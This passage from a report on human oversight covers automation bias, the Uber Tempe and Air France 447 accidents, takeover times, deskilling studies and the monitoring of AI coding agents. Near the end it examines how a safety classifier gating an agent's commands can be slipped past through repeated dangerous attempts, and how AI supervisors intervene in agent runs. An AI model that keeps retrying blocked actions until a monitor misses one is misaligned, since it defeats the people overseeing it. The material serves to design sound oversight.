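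The calculation also shows why a monitor can become harmful when the agents it checks change. If a monitor that used to miss 10% of dangerous commands begins to miss 35%, reviewers who still trust it may do worse than they would without it.

### Better advice and less effort

A more accurate machine gives wrong advice less often, but it may also give people less reason to check. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models checking as a choice. Suppose a recruiter can find out for certain whether a candidate is good by paying a cost *C*, measured as a share of the value of a correct decision. After seeing the AI's score *s*, the recruiter should check only if

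*C* ≤ P(the candidate is good, given *s*) ≤ 1 − *C*.

If *C* is 0.1, the recruiter checks when the chance, given the score, is between 10% and 90%, and otherwise follows the AI. With a more accurate AI, more candidates fall outside that range, so the recruiter checks fewer and can make more mistakes. In the model, checking never fails, which is a generous assumption about human effort.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, judging candidates by mathematical ability, which an international survey had already measured. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received AI advice that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and knew how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and were less accurate on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in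 it.

On the decision of whether to interview a candidate, the difference was not statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, puts accuracy at 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. These figures undermine the idea that people did badly because they had "fallen asleep." The better AI was right 85% of the time, so recruiters lost about ten points by overruling it instead of copying every recommendation.

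Collins also notes that the instructions praised the better AI more, so the wording may have affected how hard the recruiters worked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but thinks the difference in effort is more likely to. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people check good advice less, but it gives companies little reason to choose a worse AI to keep people alert.

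### Committing to an answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before they follow an AI's advice. The study analysed the answers of 199 online participants, who were shown photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

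| Participants who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after an answer, a wait or a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The added step recovered almost half the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. But overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that these participants also followed good advice somewhat less often. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than a simple delay.

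People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. They rated the designs with an added step as significantly more complex than those that gave advice immediately (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They wanted to use them slightly less (3.62 compared with 3.78), but this difference was not significant. The sessions were short and nothing was at stake, so a programmer who faces the extra step every day may dislike it more and look for a way around it. The added step also reduced overreliance less consistently among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

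Training may not be enough to replace such a step. Sánchez describes a more recent trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about overseers of AI agents, who are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own.

Having a reviewer judge all 1,000 of the coding team's daily actions before seeing the monitor's verdict would remove most of the time saved by automation, so the team would have to reserve this step for a few actions. For those, the reviewer could first state what the command will change and whether the user asked for that. But hiding the verdict does little if the reviewer knows that the queue contains only flagged commands. Mixing eight randomly chosen unflagged commands with the full pipeline's eight alarms would make the first judgement more meaningful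 and add about four minutes of review a day.

### Independent judgements

If neither judge sees the other's answer, neither can bias the other. Standard double reading is not always independent in this way. In MASAI's comparison group, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, whereas in the German programme two radiologists read independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

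Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and that a high enough AI score sent an examination to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged it. AuntMinnie reports that one radiologist plus the AI did about as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives. Hiding the AI's results addresses the main weakness of advice, because radiologists cannot be reassured by a negative result they have not seen.

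Someone still has to settle the disagreements, and they can throw away correct alarms. Let *M* be the number of real problems that only the machine flags, and *P* the number that only the person flags. If the settler upholds a share *q* of these alarms, the arrangement catches more than the machine alone only if

*q* > *M* / (*M* + *P*).

When two radiologists are equally good, *M* and *P* are about equal, so a consensus conference only has to uphold more than half of the real alarms to beat either of them. The required share is much higher when one judge is far better. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 800 that the testers missed, and the testers blocked six that the classifier missed. Anyone settling those 806 disagreements would have to uphold over 99% of the alarms to match the classifier.

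The formula leaves out false alarms, which are the main reason to have someone settle disagreements. Still, a coding team whose monitor is that much better than its reviewers should let either one block a command, and should lift the monitor's block only for a specific reason, such as the user confirming the deletion.

Independent judges can also make the same mistakes when they rely on the same evidence. The economist Alex Moehring told MIT IDE that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. He suggests training AI to focus on information people are not already using. For the coding team, this favours pairing a person who knows what the user wanted with a monitor that has run the command in an isolated copy. Two judges who read only the text of the command would add less to each other's assessment.

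### When a combination beats the better judge

A person who reviews a machine's decisions can correct its errors and can also spoil its right answers. If the machine is right a share *a* of the time, and the person corrects a share *k* of its errors while spoiling a share *s* of its right answers, the pair beats the machine only if

*k*(1 − *a*) > *sa*.

Suppose the person reviews the machine's answers and changes 10% of the right ones to wrong ones. To improve on the machine's accuracy, they have to correct more than 30% of its errors if it is 75% accurate, and more than 57% if it is 85% accurate. The more accurate machine's errors may also be harder to spot.

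*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for this pattern in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but trailed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the meta-analysis as finding that combinations beat people by 0.46 where people were better alone, and trailed the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better alone.

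The losses were in decision tasks, which include most oversight, while content-creation tasks showed gains. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), there was also a hint that the problem might be fading, since the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

Newer evidence does not support that hope. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers but remains statistically significant.

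In a trial of diagnosis from written cases, access to GPT-4 hardly helped doctors, according to Sánchez. Doctors with access scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

"The better of the two" is a demanding standard because the winner is picked after the experiment, when some of its apparent skill may be luck. A real team has to choose before it knows the result. The experiments also varied widely, so the averages cannot predict how any one team will do. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a human check must improve a good machine's decisions, and that assumption becomes riskier as the machines improve.

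Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The pattern fits MASAI, where software determined how much attention each examination received and radiologists decided whom to recall.

To use this evidence, the coding team would have to test the monitor alone, its reviewers alone, and the two together on the same commands. If the monitor alone does best, asking reviewers to confirm each verdict will probably make the result worse.

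## Planning how people stop the system or take over

Recognizing that an action is dangerous helps only if someone responds in time. An overseer can stop the system, correct what it is doing or take over the task.

| Intervention | What the person has to know | Example for the coding team |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Something is wrong | Pause the agent before it deletes shared branches |
| Correct | What the agent should do instead | Change the command so that it deletes only local copies |
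| Take over | The state of the whole task, and how to do it | Finish a half-completed database change by hand |

A programmer who sees "delete" next to the name of a shared repository knows enough to pause the agent. To correct the command, they must also know which branches the user wanted to delete. To take over a database change, they need to find out which tables the agent has already altered and how to finish or reverse the change. A team that promises only that "a human can intervene" has not decided whether it expects people to pause the agent, correct it or take over its work.

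### The time available

An intervention has to finish before the harm becomes irreversible. The clock starts when a person could first detect the problem, so the overseer succeeds only if

time to notice + understand + decide + act + time for the system to respond < time available.

The system's response matters because a car takes time to stop after the driver brakes.

Suppose an agent marks customer accounts for deletion, and a clean-up job permanently erases them 20 minutes later. An alarm sounds after one minute, and an engineer sees it five minutes after that. The engineer spends three minutes working out which accounts are affected, one minute deciding what to do and half a minute cancelling the job. That adds up to 10.5 minutes, so the engineer cancels the job in time. If the engineer is at lunch and takes 15 minutes to see the alarm, the total is 20.5 minutes, and the job erases the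 accounts before the engineer can cancel it.

If the agent erases the accounts directly, the command may finish in a second, too fast for any overseer to intervene. The team needs a way to block the command before it runs or to restore the accounts afterwards.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this timeline.

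| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle," "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
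| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Had not yet reacted |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer, and braked only after the impact |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second hold because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The hold gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no signal that it had begun. When the hold ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then, braking within the limits Uber had set could not prevent it, so the software did not brake hard to soften the impact.

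According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. This operator had about one second after she looked up, and the alert came too late to help anyone. But she had responded to a timely alert about 19 minutes earlier, taking control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking system. Uber's system switched these off when it was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have avoided her in 17 variations and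 hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that automatic braking could still have helped when a person had little time left to act.

A staffing change at Uber made the operator's attention more important. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. This left no second person in the car to notice hazards and gave the remaining operator an occasional reason to look away from the road.

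A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed its recordings. When they did, usually after someone reported a problem, they found operators using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The operator in the crash was streaming a television show. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight.

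The NTSB gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety measures as contributing factors. It describes her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. One crash can't establish that, since people also use phones while driving ordinary cars. But a driver who had to steer could hardly have looked down for 26.5 seconds, so the automation at least made such a long lapse possible. The crash shows the danger of relying on one person as the last safeguard without checking that they are paying attention. An attentive operator would probably have had time to act, so the crash does not show that supervising a self-driving car is impossible.

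When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that alerted an operator who looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second hold. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so the result does not show whether its original fear was justified.

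### How long drivers need

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first steering or braking. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device, when the warning was only visual and when they had not yet taken over during the experiment. They responded faster in more urgent situations.

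Conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation between drivers. A car that allows only the average time will therefore give many drivers too little, and the slowest may need much longer. The participants knew they were in an experiment, and the measure records when they acted, not whether they understood what was happening.

These results suggest that a better alert alone would not have reliably prevented the crash in Tempe. If Uber's software had sounded an alert when it detected the emergency, the operator would have had 1.2 seconds to respond. Volvo's warning would have given her 2.5 seconds, which is still less than the average takeover time. The car needed either to warn her earlier or to brake by itself.

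A later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2022), *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, examined both how fast and how well drivers took over. Doing other activities made takeovers worse, especially when those activities used the same senses or hands as driving. There was weak evidence that having less time to take over also made them worse. The information support that researchers had tested, such as extra displays, made no detectable difference. A designer should therefore not assume that an on-screen explanation will make up for a late request to take over.

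### Air France 447

Unlike the Tempe operator, who noticed the problem too late, the crew of Air France flight 447 noticed theirs within seconds but did not understand it in the four minutes before the crash. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009. About eight minutes after the captain left the cockpit, with two copilots in charge, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

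An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The crew has to lower the nose to recover. The table follows the account in the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and displays | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic thrust control also disconnected, and the left speed display soon fell from 275 to 60 knots | One copilot took control and raised the nose |
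| 11 | The aircraft began to climb | The other announced that they had lost the speeds, and later asked several times for a descent |
| 31 | The left speed display became correct again | The copilot flying made some nose-down inputs, but the climb continued |
| 46 | A continuous stall warning began | The copilot flying increased thrust and raised the nose |
| About 60 | All three speed displays agreed | The nose-up inputs continued |
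| About 100 | The speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped | The captain had just returned |
| About 130 | As the nose came down, the readings returned and so did the warning | The copilot flying had made nose-down inputs |
| 263 | The aircraft hit the sea | All 228 people on board died |

The stall warning was dangerously confusing. It stopped while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, because the speed readings had become invalid. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning restarted. Someone who took silence to mean safety would have concluded that lowering the nose had made matters worse. But the warning's stopping and restarting can't explain the earlier mistakes, because the copilot raised the nose through most of the first continuous warning, which lasted 54 seconds.

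The crew also shared the work poorly. One copilot read out the aircraft's messages in a disorganised way. He later took over the controls without announcing it clearly, and the other took them back almost immediately without saying so. Near the end, both copilots were moving their controls at the same time.

All three pilots had practised dealing with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but not in the high-altitude conditions they later met. BEA counted the lack of training in manual handling and unreliable airspeed at high altitude among the factors in the accident. The stall training BEA lists for the two copilots came from their 1998 and 2004 courses on a different aircraft, the A320.

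The autopilot disconnected before the stall, when its information became unreliable, so the crew had to take over with some of the same information missing. The timeline cannot show that the copilots lost flying skills by relying on automation, because it includes no comparison with crews who flew by hand more often. Other A330 and A340 crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise kept control of their aircraft, so the failure was recoverable.

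The coding team can avoid one version of this problem by making a monitoring failure look different from an absence of alarms. If the monitor loses access to the agent's logs, the alarm screen should show that monitoring has failed, and the agent should pause. If a reviewer were asked to approve commands by hand at that point, they would have to check them without the logs the monitor had relied on.

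### Stopping first and asking afterwards

A system that can wait safely should stop before it asks for help, so that the operator doesn't have to notice and understand the problem in the time before harm occurs. Uber's emergency design instead held back the brakes while it waited for the operator to act.

The team still has to decide what counts as a safe stop. If an agent pauses halfway through a database change, customers may see a mixture of old and new records. The team can prevent this by grouping the changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The stop also has to reach any other agents and background jobs the agent has started, since a deletion job may keep running after the agent pauses.

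According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running with no one to ask, the program ends.

If errors were independent, a classifier with a 0.4% false-alarm rate would wrongly block three harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million attempts. Real errors are not independent, because an agent often retries the same kind of action. Three consecutive blocks therefore probably mean that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misclassifying the same harmless task, and a person can help in either case.

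The limit is less reassuring if the agent keeps trying dangerous actions. Suppose each attempt has a 17% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.83³ = 43%.

This is probably too pessimistic for repeated attempts at the same action, which would tend to get the same verdict. Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer path instead of working around a block. Still, the team should consider stopping the agent after a single block if it tries to delete live data or send a password outside the company. The fallback also cannot prevent the first dangerous action that the classifier misses, because no block occurs.

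When the fallback brings in a person, manual approval is a weak safeguard, given its 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. A team could improve on it by keeping the agent paused, explaining what the classifier blocked and asking the user whether they want that result.

### Creating more time

Making an action reversible gives people more time to intervene. If the coding team's database keeps deleted accounts for 30 days, an engineer has that long to notice a mistaken deletion that would otherwise be permanent immediately. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes gives people a shorter window to cancel them. Some harm can't be undone, though. The team can replace a leaked password, but it can't retrieve customer records that someone has already copied.

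Earlier warnings also give people more time to intervene, but they rely on weaker evidence. The team could warn an engineer when an agent first connects to the live database, before it proposes a deletion. Most of these connections will be harmless, so if every one triggered a warning, the warnings would soon become easy to ignore. The system could instead respond to a connection by changing the colour of the display or limiting the agent to reading data, and pause the agent if it proposes a deletion.

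Uber's software, by contrast, tracked something in or near the road for more than four seconds without telling the operator, and treated the situation as an emergency only when almost no time remained. Better interpretation of the scene would have helped more than a louder alarm. When Uber simulated the crash with later software, the car classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it.

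### What to tell a person who takes over

Someone who takes over from an agent needs a short account of what the user asked for, what the agent has done and what it was about to do. The account should also list anything the agent cannot undo and any missing information. Without it, the person has to read the log, which can be long. Claude Code usually works for about 45 seconds before stopping, but Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of its turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

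Weaver and DeLucia's result is a reason to test such summaries before relying on them. But drivers had only seconds to use the extra information. A programmer who has paused an agent may have as long as they need, so a summary may be more useful to them than the extra information was to drivers.

The information given to a person taking over should not come entirely from the agent. An agent that mistakes the live database for the test copy will probably describe it as the test copy, passing on its mistake. The team can take the database's address, the list of changed files and the record of completed commands directly from the logs. The agent can then explain what it was trying to do, which the logs may not show.

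### Agents that ask for help

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand than new users but interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down this increase, and experienced users did still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less often because Claude Code needed less help, but neither figure measures how many problems they failed to notice.

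Human involvement also seems to decline on harder work. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so a complex task may get less supervision even though its mistakes are harder to see.

When an agent stops to ask, a person doesn't have to notice the problem first. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic trains the model partly by putting it in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of making assumptions.

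Most of these stops had little to do with danger. Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and the study did not measure how often a stop prevented harm.

Asking the user works best when the agent detects its own uncertainty. An agent that has confidently misread "clean up old branches" has no reason to ask which branches the user meant. The coding team can encourage questions about unclear requests, but it still needs a monitor for mistakes the agent misses.

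### AI supervisors that intervene during a run

Another AI model could supervise the agent and correct it before a mistake becomes irreversible. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where AI agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, such as issuing a refund or sending an email, a supervising model saw the work so far and either let the agent proceed or replaced the action with another. It could intervene only once per run, and nobody told it whether the agent would fail.

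To measure the effect of an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before the action. They applied the supervisor's change, let the same agent continue from there five times, and counted how often it completed the task correctly. They did the same with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes recovers on its own. The difference between the two success rates is the gain from intervening.

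Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The net score averages the gain over all the runs and subtracts five points for each interruption.

| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs, in percentage points | Interventions on the 25 successful runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
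| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but choosing a correction that worked and the right moment to make it was harder. Even the best supervisor raised the success rate on these runs by less than half, which is a reason to keep important actions reversible.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did about as well as the leading supervisor, although it is a small model and had produced 41 of the failing runs as the working agent. Reviewing an irreversible action before it is taken can therefore help even when the supervisor is no more capable than the agent. However, DeepSeek wrote far more reasoning before each decision than GPT-6.1 Sol did, so a smaller supervisor is not necessarily faster.

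Unlike the operator in Tempe, the supervisors had no deadline, because the simulation waited for their answer. They also had a much easier mix of cases than the coding team would, since 71% of the runs were heading for failure. If only one run in 200 were bad, a supervisor that interrupted 8% of good runs, as Gemini did, would interrupt about 16 good runs for every bad one. Those interruptions did almost no harm in the simulation because the agents usually finished the task anyway, but elsewhere a wrong refund or deletion could do serious harm.

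The test covered unintentional mistakes by small models in one simulated business. The supervisors did not face an agent that was trying to hide its actions. The differences between the supervisors are also uncertain, and the top two were not statistically distinguishable.

Canale and Soulis also gave four of the supervisors the complete record of each failed run, told them it had failed and asked for one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points this way, compared with 30.6 when it supervised live. For the other three, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Sol tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read a document or an order. The agent then had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. A team choosing an AI supervisor should test it on runs in progress, because a model that explains failures well afterwards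 may still be poor at preventing them.

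## Checking whether overseers are losing skill

An engineer who takes over a half-finished database change needs to know how to finish it. A team that has left such changes to an agent for two years can't assume that anyone on it still knows how. If its engineers do badly on a day when the agent is down, they may have lost the skill, but some may never have learned it, and others may put in less effort when a tool they are used to is missing.

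| | Example | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | An engineer who once reversed bad changes by hand no longer can | Scores fall below the engineer's own earlier scores and stay low however hard they try | Practice |
| Skill never acquired | A new engineer has always had the agent | Scores were never high, and colleagues who learned by hand do better | Teaching |
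| Lower effort | An engineer who could still spot a bad change reads it less carefully without the monitor | Scores recover once the engineer has a reason to try, or has readjusted | Motivation, or time |

People often use the word "deskilling" for several different problems. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) applies it to doctors who found less when working without AI, programmers who learned less when using it, and accountants who forgot their routines. A refresher course would do little for someone who still has the skill but isn't trying.

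### Two colonoscopy studies

The most discussed evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

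Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it only on some dates. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

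A Norwegian trial found no significant fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.)

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
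| Doctors | 19, with over 2,000 colonoscopies each | 6 with over 1,000 each, and 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| When they worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | After it had gone |
| Length | Six months | Three and a half years |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma | Any polyp that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm |
| Experienced doctors' detection without AI | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
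| Odds ratio, with 95% confidence interval | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a detection after exposure to AI with the odds before, so 1 means no change. The Norwegian doctors started at 28.3%, and their interval runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. The Polish odds ratio would have lowered their rate to 21%, so the Norwegian trial is evidence against a loss that large. But the two intervals overlap, and a rough test of the difference between the odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the studies may disagree partly by chance.

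The studies also tested different kinds of exposure. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once AI is withdrawn. Such fading would fit lower effort better than lost skill. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani doubts that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. Lenharo quotes the Polish researchers describing clinicians becoming "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI.

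An eye-tracking study suggests a possible mechanism. People's eyes travelled less over colonoscopy videos when the software was on, and if that habit carries over to days without AI, doctors will miss growths they could still recognise. But not every study of doctors who keep using AI finds a drop. Pedersen and colleagues cite three years of observations by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, although the doctors may also have improved with experience over that time.

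Whether a trial detects skill loss may also depend on the outcome it measures. The Norwegian measure left out polyps under 5 mm, and AI helps most with finding small growths. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised detection of adenomas of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If reliance on AI mainly makes doctors worse at finding small adenomas, the Norwegian trial could have missed it.

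Two other measures in the Polish study did not fall significantly, but this is weaker evidence against skill loss than the study's critics suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls the results hard to reconcile with real skill loss. However, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate, and the change only narrowly missed significance. The average number of advanced adenomas held steady at about 0.06, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

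The obvious differences between the Polish patients do not explain the result either. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. Adjusting for patient differences moved the odds ratio from about 0.73 to 0.69, a slightly larger fall in detection.

Workload is a more convincing alternative explanation. Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, and the study did not report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the looking. The Norwegian trial set a target number of procedures for each phase, so its totals don't show how busy its doctors were.

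Norway's mix of patients also changed slightly. In the last phase, experienced doctors saw fewer people who had come for follow-up after a polyp or cancer, and they found something in about half of those patients. Weighting each reason for the examination by its detection rate predicts a fall in the overall detection rate of about 0.6 percentage points, roughly half of the 1.1 points observed.

A bigger limitation is that Norway's experienced doctors did no better with AI (26.7%) than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. People who gain little from a tool have little reason to depend on it, so the results for these doctors are weak evidence of what happens to people who depend on AI.

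The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after AI was removed. The last figure overstates any lasting improvement, because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Once the analysis adjusted for who did each procedure, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03, which is almost no change. These doctors also gained about a year and a half of experience between those phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

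Together, the studies make a temporary drop in effort or attention more plausible than a lasting loss of skill. Researchers could test this directly by taking AI away from the Polish doctors for several months and measuring whether their detection recovered.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Two periods can differ by several points through luck alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about this many cases in each period:

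*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, that is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.06² ≈ 820.

Halving the fall to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, so detecting a three-point fall rather than a six-point one from the same starting rate takes about 3,400 cases per period. The Polish study had 795 cases in one period and 648 in the other, somewhat fewer than even a six-point fall requires. Norway's experienced doctors did over 1,000 procedures in each phase, enough to detect a six-point fall but far too few to detect a three-point one. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures per phase in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the sample-size formula gives about 1,370.

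The formula also treats every case as independent, although one doctor's procedures resemble each other. When a study compares separate groups of doctors, the usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of procedures per doctor and *ρ* is the correlation between two procedures by the same doctor. With 43 procedures each and a correlation of 0.02, the 820 becomes about 1,500. Testing the same doctors twice removes the steady differences between them, but some may improve while others decline, so a study needs many doctors as well as many procedures.

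Results for individuals are even less reliable. Pedersen and colleagues counted three experienced doctors who "deskilled" and three who "upskilled." But if a doctor's true rate stayed at 28%, the rates in two batches of 100 procedures would still differ by more than six points about a third of the time, by chance.

### Which skills last

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and their experience suggests that some skills survive disuse better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, although only two said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to steer) turned off.

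The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to, only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures.

| What failed | Pilots who noticed a problem | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it |
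|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% |

The pilots found it easier to notice that something was wrong than to handle it. With the faulty altimeter, three-quarters of them strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, as they did on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 pilots triggered a stall warning, and eight of them triggered it at least four times.

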